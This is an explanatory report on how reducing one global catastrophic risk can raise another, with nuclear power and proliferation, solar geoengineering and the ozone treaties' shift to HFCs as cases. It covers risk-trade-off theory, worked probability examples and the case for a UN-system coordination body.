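# When reducing one global catastrophic risk increases another, and how the UN system might manage it

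## The risks, the bodies that govern them, and what a conflict between them is

A country that replaces a coal plant with a nuclear power station cuts its carbon emissions, which helps limit climate change, but it may also move closer to being able to build a nuclear weapon. Engineers who run a civil programme learn skills that a weapons programme needs, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can enrich it further, to weapons grade. Most countries with reactors have never built a weapon, so the danger depends a good deal on which country is building and how it is inspected. States still took the danger seriously enough to address it alongside peaceful nuclear technology in the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The treaty's three pillars are stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, preventing an arms race, and advancing peaceful nuclear technology under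 safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody is diverting civil material to weapons. Its members reaffirmed all three pillars in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that the IAEA said it had lost "continuity of knowledge" over Iran's enriched uranium, meaning that it no longer had an unbroken record of the material. Iran replied that war had made inspections impossible. The article also notes that an agreement with the United States made possible a civil nuclear programme in Saudi Arabia.

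In the power-station case, climate change is the *target risk*, which the government sets out to reduce, and the spread of nuclear weapons is the *countervailing risk*, which the same action increases. A choice in which lowering the target risk raises a countervailing risk is a *risk-risk trade-off*. Some actions instead lower a second risk along with the target, and that extra reduction is a *co-benefit*. For example, disease surveillance that helps a health ministry spot a natural outbreak early can also help it spot a deliberate one.

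Climate change and nuclear war are both *global catastrophic risks*. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) defines these as risks that could plausibly kill 10% or more of the world's population, which today means more than 800 million people. The Second World War, which killed roughly 3%, falls well below that threshold. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Global Challenges Foundation, 2026) sets no numerical threshold and refers to an event or process that can threaten "a large part of humanity, across multiple continents". Under either definition, an action can increase such a risk without causing a catastrophe. For example, another state acquiring nuclear weapons kills nobody by itself, but it creates more ways for a nuclear war to start.

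States govern each of these problems through a *regime*, which is the set of treaties, organisations and accepted rules that deal with it. When several regimes bear on the same problem and none is in charge, scholars call them a *regime complex*. The regime complex for nuclear weapons includes two treaties that no court or committee ranks. Under the NPT, five states may keep their nuclear weapons while they negotiate disarmament. The newer Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans the weapons for every member. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the newer treaty's first review conference closed on 4 December 2026 with a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence". The nuclear powers have not joined the treaty.

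### Linked risks, scarce money and harmful remedies

Writers on catastrophe often call the risks "interconnected", and the word runs together several relations that call for different responses.

One risk can make another worse. Drought and failed harvests may raise the chance of war, and war may destroy the hospitals needed to contain an epidemic. *Navigating the Complex Intersections of Diverse Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bajema and Rezzonico, 2021) examines links among ecological disruption, climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. In the foreword to the Global Challenges Foundation's latest report, Orback (2026) describes climate as "increasingly intertwined with peace and security" and concludes that nobody can address such risks in isolation. But links of this kind don't force a choice between reducing one risk and reducing the other. If climate stress makes war more likely, cutting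 emissions lowers both risks, which strengthens the case for cutting them.

Efforts to reduce different risks can also compete for money. According to Rhodes and Kemp, the Biological Weapons Convention had a support unit of three people in 2019, while the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had around 500 staff and about €70 million a year. A larger budget would resolve this competition, because inspecting chemical plants does not itself make germs more dangerous.

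The power station is different because the remedy itself causes the harm. More money would pay for more inspectors, who might catch a diversion sooner, but the enrichment plant would still be able to enrich uranium for weapons. A risk-risk trade-off exists only when the action itself causes the harm in this way.

In practice the relations overlap. Suppose that a nuclear power programme spreads weapons capability a little and slows warming a little, and that warming raises the chance of war. The programme then raises the risk of war by one route and lowers it by another, so an analyst has to work out the net effect before calling war a countervailing risk. The purpose of an action also matters. Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape (2026), in *A system under stress*, warn that states seeking strategic advantage are entangling nuclear forces with cyber and space systems, so that a misperception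 or a technical fault could cause unintended escalation. This danger is serious, but it is a risk-risk trade-off only where a government entangles the systems to reduce another catastrophic risk, rather than to gain military advantage.

### Who governs what

The broadest survey of these regimes is by Luke Kemp and Catherine Rhodes of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They wrote it as a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish body that funds work on global governance (Kemp and Rhodes 2019; reprinted as Rhodes and Kemp 2024). They took their list of risks largely from the foundation's 2018 report, with two changes. They merged pandemics with biological and chemical warfare, because many of the same organisations handle both, and they treated ecological collapse, along with inequality, as a driver of catastrophe rather than a hazard. That left eight hazards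 and two drivers.

For each hazard, Rhodes and Kemp drew a diagram of the regime complex and summarised what it covers, where the gaps are and what needs attention. The diagrams centre on treaties and intergovernmental organisations but also include expert networks, because experts do much of the existing governance for asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions. Rhodes and Kemp describe the result as representative but not exhaustive, and they graded the gaps by their own judgement.

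The nuclear regime has weakened since 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in 2026 without a successor, and no negotiations are under way, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). That piece is an editorial from a group that campaigns for arms control, and it is scornful of the American, Russian and Chinese presidents, who met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It cites their promise of "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", which came with no limits on weapons. In May 2026 the members of the NPT failed, for the third review conference in a row, to agree on a closing document. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a sentence saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons "a very important reason" for the failure, the Arms Control Association reported from New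 York. The United States insisted on including the sentence, and Iran refused to accept it.

Climate diplomacy broke down in a similar way. Members of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the central climate treaty, meet every year. Their 2026 meeting, COP31 in Antalya, ended on 22 November without an overall agreement, for the first time since 2009. According to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), a group of oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, blocked any mention of fossil fuels, and more than 130 parties would not accept a text without one. The meeting did adopt many lesser items, though Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) calls several of them fairly limited or procedural. The United States also left the Paris Agreement, the UNFCCC's 2015 accord on limiting warming, on 27 January 2026, according to Harvard Law School.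 Its withdrawal from the UNFCCC itself takes effect on 27 February 2027, under the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026).

| Risk | Main treaty or body | Chief gap | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | NPT, with IAEA safeguards; Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | No treaty limits US and Russian strategic arsenals; the nuclear powers reject the ban | December 2026, Arms Control Association and Arete News |
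| Climate change | UNFCCC and Paris Agreement | A few states can block any joint text; the largest historical emitter is leaving | November 2026, European Parliament Research and Harvard Law School |
| Pandemics and biological weapons | International Health Regulations of the World Health Organization (WHO); Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention | No system for verifying that states keep the weapons ban; weak national capacity to contain outbreaks | 2019, Rhodes and Kemp |
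| Advanced AI | No dedicated treaty; talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | No international law directly governs the development of highly capable systems | 2019, Rhodes and Kemp |
| Asteroid impact | UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, with expert networks for warning and deflection | Little preparation for an impact that nobody prevents | 2019, Rhodes and Kemp |
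| Solar geoengineering | No dedicated treaty; non-binding decisions under the Convention on Biological Diversity | No binding rules on research or use | 2019, Rhodes and Kemp |

Some of the 2019 entries are more out of date than others. In May 2025 the World Health Assembly, which governs the WHO, adopted a Pandemic Agreement, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. Neither step created inspections for biological weapons or binding rules for companies training AI systems. Mineur and colleagues still find diplomacy on military AI too slow and fragmented to keep up with the technology.

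Asteroids are the best governed of these risks, at least for detection and warning. Once the probability of an impact passes 1%, a coordinated international response begins. Mineur and colleagues put the risk of a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's main system of currents far higher, but find no comparable arrangement for it. The effort put into governing a risk is therefore not proportional to its size. One reason may be that few states lose anything when astronomers share data, whereas limits on missiles or oil affect states with a great deal to lose.

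Solar geoengineering refers to proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight away from it. The most discussed is *stratospheric aerosol injection*, which would put reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Although solar geoengineering is a proposed remedy for climate change, Kemp and Rhodes list it among the hazards, so a countervailing risk in effect has its own diagram. The rules on it are limited. A 1976 convention forbids hostile modification of the environment, but its preamble describes peaceful uses favourably. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity decided against large-scale geoengineering until the science could justify it, with an exception for small controlled experiments. That decision is not binding, and the United States, which Rhodes and Kemp name as one of the most credible potential developers, does not belong to the convention.

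### The question that the mapping left open

Kemp and Rhodes concluded that the governance of catastrophic risk is fragmented in both membership and mandates, and that no central body has the power to coordinate responses or foresee new dangers. The Global Challenges Foundation's staff said much the same in 2026. Mineur and colleagues describe the environmental part as "one agency for forests, another for oceans, a third for emissions". The staff's agreement adds little independent evidence, since the foundation commissioned Kemp and Rhodes's map and exists to promote stronger global governance. The map's details are better evidence, because anyone can check who has joined a treaty and what its text covers.

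Fragmentation does not prove conflict, since separate bodies could work on separate problems without getting in one another's way. But Rhodes and Kemp argue that contradictions and duplicated work become more likely as rules and forums multiply. They add that many existing bodies are already short of money and that poorer states struggle to send people to all the meetings. Both problems also count against setting up another body, which would need its own funds and delegates.

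Because the map has a separate diagram for each risk, it shows gaps within a regime but not conflicts between regimes. The accompanying text mentions such conflicts only in passing. The account of the climate regime, for example, notes that hydrofluorocarbons, which industry adopted to replace chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, are potent greenhouse gases. The account of disease control notes that a protocol on sharing the benefits of genetic resources may interact with the exchange of virus samples among laboratories. The text does not collect such cases or examine how common they are.

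Rhodes and Kemp include closer study of coordination and conflict between the different areas of catastrophic risk among their five closing recommendations. If there are areas where acting on one risk could worsen another, they write, then "a UN-system-wide coordination body could be a useful resource". The UN system is the United Nations together with its specialised agencies, funds, programmes and related treaty secretariats. A coordination body here would be an office or committee that finds and handles conflicts between regimes without replacing them. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, a committee of agency heads, already works on coherence across the system. Rhodes and Kemp mention it for its interest in foresight and for a strategy on AI, not as a place to settle conflicts between risks.

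The recommendation depends on a condition that was left untested, and it names no pair of risks that meets that condition. It also doesn't specify what powers the body would have, or how its staff should compare a risk that an action lowers with one that the same action raises.

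## Theory: how one risk can be weighed against another

Lawyers and policy analysts have compared target risks with countervailing risks for decades, though mostly for dangers smaller than global catastrophes, such as unsafe drinking water, car crashes and pesticides. *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995) collected American case studies of this kind and drew a general account from them.

### Why a body with one target misses side effects

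In one chapter, John Graham examined fuel economy rules for new cars. Carmakers complied partly by building smaller vehicles, whose occupants were more likely to die in a crash. In another chapter, Susan Putnam and Jonathan Wiener studied the effects of putting less chlorine in public water. This would prevent some cancers, but they expected the increase in water-borne disease to outweigh that benefit. Other countervailing risks were trivial. Paul Anderson and Wiener found that the cancer risk from toxic chemicals in fish was tiny compared with the risk of heart disease that people avoid by eating fish in a lower-fat diet.

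Graham and Wiener classified countervailing risks by the type of harm and by who suffers it, according to *What's the Risk in Risk?* (1996), Esty's review of their book.

| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Same type of harm | Risk offset | Risk transfer |
| Different type of harm | Risk substitution | Risk transformation |

Chlorinating drinking water is a risk substitution, because the same people exchange the risk of one disease for the risk of another. A nuclear power programme that helps spread nuclear weapons would usually be a risk transformation, because the harm changes from climate damage to war, and the people killed in the war may not be the people the emissions cuts protect.

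*Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener 2020) lists the explanations from the book for why regulators miss such effects. Agencies have a mission, and sometimes the law gives them no authority beyond it. Different institutions handle different subjects. Officials, like everyone else, rely on mental shortcuts, and looking further takes time. Esty illustrates these shortcuts with the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which caused far more outrage than the steady, well-documented harm from burning coal.

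Graham and Wiener call the remaining explanation the *omitted voice*. The people who bear a side effect often have no part in the decision, because they live outside the regulator's territory or because the harm is spread so thinly that nobody organises against it. Esty compares the result to an externality, the economist's term for a cost that a decision-maker imposes on others. In his example, a well-organised neighbourhood blocks a waste incinerator, which then goes to a community with less influence. With global catastrophes, the omitted voices include people not yet born, who cannot object at a climate conference today even if its decisions make them more likely to die in a nuclear war in 2080.

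Esty places much of the blame on Congress rather than the agencies, because its members wrote the laws piecemeal and sat on dozens of committees, each responsible for one problem. An EPA official who moved money to a larger risk could expect an angry hearing from the committee whose problem lost funding. The UN system is fairly similar, in that member states negotiate each treaty separately and give each secretariat its own mandate. Telling secretariats to think more broadly would therefore not by itself free them to act on what they found.

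Graham and Wiener urged decision-makers at every level to "treat the whole patient", but they rejected a "physician king", a single national or international agency with power to settle every trade-off. They proposed a modest central office to oversee the other agencies and, Wiener recalls, a council of risk analysts to look ahead and resolve conflicts between them. Esty found this timid. If specialisation blinds regulators, he argued, the logical remedy is a small expert group with authority across agencies, as the judge Stephen Breyer had proposed. But Esty and Breyer had in mind a group inside one government, under a president who could enforce its conclusions, and the UN system has no such executive.

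### Identify, weigh, redesign

Thirty years after the book, *Multi-Risk Governance of Solar Radiation Modification* (Wiener, Felgenhauer and Borsuk, 2025) restated the method in three steps. First, analysts list how each policy option would raise or lower every important risk. They then weigh those effects and choose the option that reduces overall risk the most. Finally, they look for a *risk-superior option*, one that reduces both the target risk and the countervailing risk.

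The list should include cases where an action worsens the risk it is meant to reduce. Air conditioning, for example, protects people from a hotter climate, but the electricity it uses can add to emissions. Wiener and colleagues drew up such lists for cutting emissions, adapting to warming and solar geoengineering. They did not quantify the effects at that stage, so the lists identify effects to examine but not which ones are large.

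A policy may still be worth pursuing if it creates a countervailing risk, because that risk may be small compared with the reduction in the target risk and any co-benefits. Wiener and colleagues argue that even when the countervailing risk is large, the right response may be a different policy that still reduces the target risk. They also reject endless analysis, arguing that the effort spent on each side effect should depend on how much it could change the choice.

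Wiener uses car airbags to illustrate a risk-superior option. Early airbags saved adults but killed some children. Regulators could protect both groups, because children could ride in the back seat and engineers could design airbags that adjusted to the person in front of them. The case is encouraging, but the deaths could be counted, the cause was clear, and engineers could test a fix and try again, which may not be true of other risks.

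### The simplest test

If no redesign removes the conflict, someone has to weigh the two risks. Take two possible catastrophes, A and B, that are independent, so that neither makes the other more or less likely. Suppose also that they are equally bad, and that suffering both would be no worse than suffering one. Let *a* and *b* be their probabilities over some period before an action, and *a′* and *b′* their probabilities after it. The chance of escaping A is 1 − *a* and the chance of escaping B is 1 − *b*. Because the two are independent, the chance of escaping both is the product, and the action helps when it raises that product:

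(1 − *a′*)(1 − *b′*) > (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Suppose risk A starts at 2% and risk B at 1%. The chance of escaping both is then 0.98 × 0.99, or 97.02%. If an action halves A to 1% but raises B to 2%, that chance doesn't change. If B instead rises only to 1.5%, the chance improves to about 97.5%. If B rises to 3%, it falls to about 96.0%.

When probabilities are this small, a one-percentage-point reduction in A offsets roughly a one-percentage-point increase in B. This approximation is less accurate for larger probabilities. Suppose A falls from 40% to 20% and B starts at 10%. The formula puts the break-even point for B at 32.5%, whereas simple subtraction gives 30%. They differ because both catastrophes might happen, in which case preventing only one would not have helped.

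Unequal harms change the answer much more. Write *H*<sub>A</sub> and *H*<sub>B</sub> for the harm each catastrophe would do, and assume that the harms add up if both happen. The action now lowers expected harm when

(*a* − *a′*) × *H*<sub>A</sub> > (*b′* − *b*) × *H*<sub>B</sub>

Suppose A would kill a tenth of humanity and B would kill everyone. If only deaths count, B is ten times as bad as A, so the one-point fall in A offsets a rise in B of only a tenth of a point, from 1% to 1.1%. People who also count the generations that would never be born would consider B far more than ten times as bad, and would accept an even smaller rise. Two analysts who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about whether to take the action.

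Links between the risks matter too. Suppose again that the harms are equal and the starting probabilities are 2% for A and 1% for B, but that B happens only as a consequence of A, in half of the cases where A occurs. The chance of escaping both is now 98%, because B never occurs without A. Halving A also halves B, to 0.5%, which is a co-benefit. If the action also opens a new route to B that is independent of A, it breaks even when that route has a probability of about 1%, which brings the total for B to about 1.5%. An analyst who wrongly assumed that A and B were independent would see A fall by one point and B rise by half a point, and would approve an action that has no net benefit. Wiener makes the broader point that joint effects need not equal the sum of separate ones, since hazards can reinforce or offset each other.

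The calculation should also include co-benefits. In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, Rascoff and Revesz (2002) argued that analysts in this tradition counted the harmful side effects of regulation but left out the helpful ones, which biased the results against regulation. They proposed "ancillary benefit analysis" to correct this. Wiener replies that the 1995 book had already called for counting both, though he grants that later writers developed the point in more detail. Leaving out co-benefits can reverse a decision. Suppose the action in the first example also cuts the probability of a third, independent catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. B could then rise to almost 2.5%, instead of 2%, before the action did net harm.

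### When averting one catastrophe makes the next one dearer

Catastrophes can also be linked because efforts to avert them compete for money. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's page *Cross-Risk Evaluation & Prioritization* gives the example of a philanthropist, who can donate each dollar only once. In *Averting Catastrophes*, the economists Martin and Pindyck (2015) apply the same problem to a whole economy and show that paying to avert every catastrophe can be a mistake even when averting each one, taken alone, is worth the cost.

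Their simplest example has two periods, today and a later date. Consumption is 1 today and would stay at 1 without catastrophes. Two catastrophes are certain to strike at the later date unless society averts them, and each halves consumption. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption in both periods. Welfare in a period is −1 divided by consumption, so a given loss reduces welfare more when people are poorer. Future welfare counts as much as present welfare. The three policies compare as follows.

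| Policy | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Averting both catastrophes is better than doing nothing, but averting exactly one is best. When society faces both, it would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to avert one, which is more than the 35% cost. It would give up 60% to avert both, which is less than double the amount for one. Once it has paid to avert the first, it would give up only 33% of its remaining consumption to avert the second, which still costs 35%.

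In the same example, society would pay 33% to avert a catastrophe if it were the only threat, but 40% if a second one also threatened, because people already impoverished by the second would suffer more from any further loss. An analyst who studies climate change alone can therefore undervalue action against it.

In the full model, catastrophes arrive at random and can recur. Martin and Pindyck sum up their main result as "benefits add, costs multiply". If *B* is the benefit of averting a catastrophe and *K* is the cost of averting it, both measured in utility, the best set to avert is the one with the highest value of 1 plus the sum of the *B*s, divided by the product of the (1 + *K*)s. Suppose one catastrophe has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and two others each have a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. Averting only the large one scores 1.33 and averting all three scores 1.37. Averting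 only the two smaller ones scores 1.41, so starting with the worst danger and working down the list would miss the best policy.

None of this is yet a risk-risk trade-off. In the two-period example, averting one catastrophe leaves the other just as likely and as destructive, and the two conflict only because society has less left to spend. Martin and Pindyck do extend the model to directly related catastrophes, but there a policy against one also reduces the other, as when a policy against nuclear terrorism also reduces bioterrorism. They merge the two into one catastrophe whose rate is the sum of the separate rates, and the same policy removes both. They also allow a policy to reduce each by a different proportion.

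Martin and Pindyck do not work out a policy that raises the rate of one catastrophe while lowering another's, but their model can accommodate one because the benefit of removing a danger is proportional to how often it strikes. For illustration, they estimate a benefit of 0.189 from eliminating a "mega-virus", at a cost of 0.020, and a benefit of 0.049 from eliminating bioterrorism. A research programme that eliminated the virus but doubled the rate of bioterrorism would therefore have a net benefit of 0.189 − 0.049, or 0.140, still well above the cost. That result depends on figures that Martin and Pindyck call rough.

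### Probabilities nobody has, and harms with no common scale

All of these calculations start from probabilities, but the largest dangers have no long record from which to estimate them. Sunstein (2014), writing on cost-benefit analysis, uses economists' old distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty. He notes that regulators may know that costs and benefits lie somewhere in a wide range without being able to say how likely each point in it is. Martin and Pindyck had plenty of data on floods, storms and earthquakes, but for nuclear terrorism they relied on several authors' subjective estimates.

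The usual reply is that a decision may not need an exact probability. As in the break-even example, an analyst can calculate how much B would have to rise to cancel the gain on A. If every credible estimate of the rise in B is below that point, the decision is the same whichever estimate is right. Martin and Pindyck similarly recommend trying ranges of values to see which ones change the answer. If credible estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, this method can identify which number matters, but the analyst still needs another way to estimate it.

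Regulators also cannot always start cautiously and correct their mistakes later. Wiener favours rules that officials revise as evidence comes in, but he makes an exception for catastrophes that might end civilisation, which would be too rare to learn from and too destructive to wait for. Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that this inability to learn, more than uncertainty itself, is the best reason to act in advance. He adds that the precautions could themselves create catastrophic trade-offs, so regulators still need to compare risks where the evidence is thinnest.

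Even when the probabilities are well estimated, the harms may have no common scale. Esty reports the philosopher Mark Sagoff's argument that environmental policy is a matter of values and so belongs to politics, not to economic calculation. Esty replies that people manage to choose between ice cream and newspapers, which are also incommensurable. This shows that choice is possible, but not that an official has weighed the harms correctly. The analogy is also weak in one respect, because somebody buying ice cream bears the consequences personally, whereas a government trades some people's safety for other people's.

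Deaths offer a partial common scale, since war, famine and disease all cause them. But converting deaths into other losses requires a value judgement. Martin and Pindyck treat the death of a given fraction of the population as at least as bad as the loss of five times that fraction of consumption. They derive that figure by valuing a life at six times lifetime consumption, from a published range of three to ten times. Their results also depend on how averse society is to large losses. At one level of aversion, the best policy averts five of their seven catastrophes but not climate change. At a higher level, the best policy adds climate change and drops bioterrorism. Policymakers have to choose the level because measurement can't determine it.

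Esty accepts much of this. He distinguishes a "hard" version of the analysis, which puts money values on everything and bases the decision on the total, from a "soft" version, which informs a political decision. He defends risk comparison on the grounds that officials will make the trade-off anyway, and those who refuse to make it openly will make it by guesswork or under pressure from lobbyists. This is a strong argument for writing the comparison down, but a much weaker one for basing the decision on the total.

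### Who bears the risk, and who does the comparing

A total also doesn't show who gains and who loses, so the simple test gives the same answer whether an action spreads a new danger evenly or concentrates it on one poor region. McLaren (2023), in *Governing Emerging Solar Geoengineering*, argues that people with power can manage risk and even profit from it, while for people in insecure work it is only a threat. He wants those most exposed, such as indigenous peoples and impoverished communities, to help set the terms of the analysis and not just comment on its results.

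Wiener and colleagues answer that nobody can invite the affected groups without first working out who they are, and that listing the effects on every risk does this. They are right that this must come first, but identifying a group gives it no say in the decision, and gains to others can still outweigh its losses. A decision-maker who thinks some losses are unacceptable whatever the total would need a separate rule to protect the people who bear them. Esty hints at such a rule when he says that "some notion of fundamental rights" should limit comparisons of welfare.

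Some critics would avoid weighing risks by relying on the *precautionary principle*. Under the version that states adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The principle gives clear guidance when doing nothing is safe, but in a risk-risk trade-off doing nothing is also dangerous, so both sides can invoke it.

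In *Geoengineering* (2021), an editorial in *Science*, Parson argues against blocking research on solar geoengineering. He grants that possible harms can justify rejecting an activity, but only if the alternative is known to be acceptable. Here the alternative is severe climate change, reduced by emissions cuts that may fall short and that carry their own risks. Blocking research also might not prevent use, since a government in a crisis could still use the technology, but less competently. He concludes that precaution "cannot selectively target risks from one climate response".

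Parson's symmetry argument is sound, but it doesn't settle which danger is greater. He says that suppressing research would probably make the feared harms more likely, and he gives reasons but no measurement. A sceptic who expects research to create momentum towards use could accept the symmetry and still conclude that research is the greater danger. *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle and the Search for Climate Safety*, a study of European law, concludes more modestly that when precaution can justify either choice, the principle still requires officials to review the relevant science comprehensively before they decide, but leaves them wide discretion over the decision.

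McLaren is most doubtful about the people who compare the risks. He argues that technical experts concentrate on risks they can model and quantify, so they tend to underestimate political dangers such as war or a government's retreat from emissions cuts. Security analysts plan for the worst case and for adversaries who adapt, so they may overestimate the same dangers and move the subject into secrecy. Both groups take the decision away from democratic politics. Two competent offices could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same trade-off, and the choice of office would decide the outcome.

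He also objects to mismatched scenarios. Studies of solar geoengineering often assume that a single, well-behaved world authority runs it, then compare the result with a future in which emissions policy fails. The invented figures from the simplest test show how much this can matter. Suppose the action always brings A down to 1%, but without it A would stand at 2% if other policies went well and 4% if they went badly. Suppose also that the action would raise B from 1% to 1.5% if states managed it well and to 4% if they managed it badly. Pairing bad policy elsewhere with good management makes the action appear to cut A by three points and raise B by half a point, while the opposite pairing makes it appear to cut A by one point and raise B by three. McLaren proposes comparing good cases with good, bad with bad, and unlikely extremes with unlikely extremes. A coordination body could adopt that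 rule without agreeing on any probabilities.

The framing of a comparison can also mislead. Legal Planet's *Comparing the Risks of Climate Change and Geoengineering* (2023) warns that when advocates compare an existential climate risk with a technology that might reduce it, pursuing the technology seems the only possible conclusion, even though doing so might trigger a nuclear conflict. McLaren calls the choice between geoengineering and the remaining climate risk a "false binary", because other policies could reduce that risk too. On this point he is close to the people he criticises. He cites Graham and Wiener on risk-superior options, and suggests looking for them in stronger adaptation, local cooling and an economy that uses less. Each of these would need the same scrutiny for side effects.

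McLaren still thinks there are sound reasons to compare the dangers of developing solar geoengineering with those of not developing it, provided that analysts leave the risks they cannot calculate to open political judgement instead of giving them arbitrary numbers. He also wants them to repeat the comparison at each important decision, starting with large research programmes, because a technology can become hard to stop before anyone has formally decided to use it.

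## Measured effects: ozone, clean-air and climate rules

Rules against one environmental danger have several times worsened another, by amounts that scientists could estimate from measurements. None of these side effects was a global catastrophe, since each added at most a few tenths of a degree of warming, which would not by itself kill a tenth of humanity. The cases are still informative because governments actually adopted these rules, so nobody has to guess the probabilities. They also show how long it can take to notice and repair a conflict between two regimes.

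### How protecting the ozone layer slowed warming

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard gases in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light. Many North Americans stopped buying the sprays, and several governments restricted them. World production fell from about 910,000 tonnes a year to 850,000 by 1979, but demand for refrigerants, solvents and foams then pushed it up to about 1,170,000 tonnes by 1987. That year, states adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limits how much of these gases countries may produce and consume.

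CFCs also trap heat, so the protocol had a large co-benefit for the climate. *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate* (Velders, Andersen and colleagues, 2007) estimated it by comparing actual emissions with a scenario in which the use of ozone-depleting gases had kept growing by 2–3% a year after 1987. The paper measured the difference in *radiative forcing*, the change in the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it, in watts per square metre (W/m²). For scale, carbon dioxide had a forcing of about 1.8 W/m² in 2010.

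| Effect of the protocol on forcing in 2010 | W/m² |
|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting gases avoided | −0.28 to −0.33 |
| Cooling lost because more ozone survived | +0.06 |
| Warming from replacement HFCs | +0.02 |
| Net effect | −0.20 to −0.25 |

The Montreal Protocol prevented as much forcing as carbon dioxide would have added in 7 to 12 years. The net saving in 2010 was equivalent to 9.7–12.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The first target of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, was a cut of about 2 billion tonnes a year.

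The comparison is with a hypothetical world without the Montreal Protocol. Velders and colleagues concede that in that world, states would almost certainly have put CFCs into the Kyoto Protocol, so some of the saving would have come anyway, though later. Estimates of the saving are also higher when they assume faster growth without the protocol. The protocol's scientific panel, as quoted by Common Dreams, found that the phase-out avoids about 0.5–1°C of warming by mid-century compared with uncontrolled growth of 3–3.5% a year, a scenario the panel itself calls extreme.

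Scientists have also disagreed about the second row of the table. Ozone is a greenhouse gas, so destroying it cools the planet and offsets some of the warming from CFCs. Velders and colleagues put the offset at about a fifth, whereas a 2005 assessment had put it at nearly half. Some later estimates were even larger and cast doubt on whether the protocol had helped the climate much. Friedel, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confirming the substantial contribution of ozone-depleting halocarbon emissions to global warming*, using several models that simulate ozone loss realistically. They found that ozone-depleting halocarbons had a net warming effect of about 0.2 W/m² in 2014, and that without them the world would have warmed about 20% less in the second half of the twentieth century. The climate co-benefit therefore seems well established, though its exact size is still uncertain.

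### The replacement gases

Industry replaced some CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not destroy ozone. HFCs trap heat, but usually less than the gases they replaced. Over a century, a tonne of the common refrigerant CFC-12 has the same warming effect as 10,720 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 1,410 tonnes for its main replacement, HFC-134a. Replacing CFC-12 with an equal mass of HFC-134a therefore cuts the warming by 87%.

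Whether HFCs were a countervailing risk therefore depends on the comparison. Switching to them helped the climate compared with continuing to use CFCs, but harmed it compared with using substitutes that barely warm the planet. Such substitutes often existed. Industry had eliminated about 80% of the use of ozone-depleting gases without turning to other fluorocarbons, through different chemicals, redesigned products, conservation and doing without.

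The warming from HFCs was small at first and grew with the demand for cooling. By 2016 HFC consumption was rising by 10–15% a year. *Projections of hydrofluorocarbon (HFC) emissions and the resulting global warming* (Velders, Daniel and colleagues, 2022) projects future emissions from those inferred from air samples taken around the world. Without controls, HFCs would add 0.28–0.44°C of warming by 2100. National rules already in force in the European Union, the United States, Japan and elsewhere would reduce that to 0.14–0.31°C. If every country also complied with the Kigali Amendment, the 2016 agreement that brought HFCs under the Montreal Protocol, HFCs would add about 0.04°C.

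On these figures, all the controls together avoid 0.24–0.40°C of warming, of which Kigali accounts for 0.10–0.27°C. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing from the office that serves the ozone treaties, gives a higher figure for the amendment, "up to 0.5°C". That is the top of an older range, and it comes from a comparison with a world without controls. Velders and colleagues found that actual emissions in 2017–2019 were about 20% below the earlier projection, before Kigali could have had much direct effect, though companies may have been anticipating it. Their projections also exclude HFC-23, a factory by-product that accounted for about 15% of the forcing from HFCs in 2019, according to IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a briefing from an advocacy group that cites the protocol's scientific panel.

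### From warning to repair

The Montreal Protocol covered gases that destroy ozone, while the Kyoto Protocol covered HFCs, carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases. A country could therefore meet its ozone obligations by switching to HFCs, which the Kyoto Protocol was meant to limit. The Kyoto Protocol set targets for only 40 countries, so in most of the world nothing restricted the switch.

In 2002 the members of both treaties asked for a joint study. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, wrote it with the Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, whose members know the industries involved. According to a guide from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the question was how to tackle both problems "without making unacceptable trade-offs or compromises".

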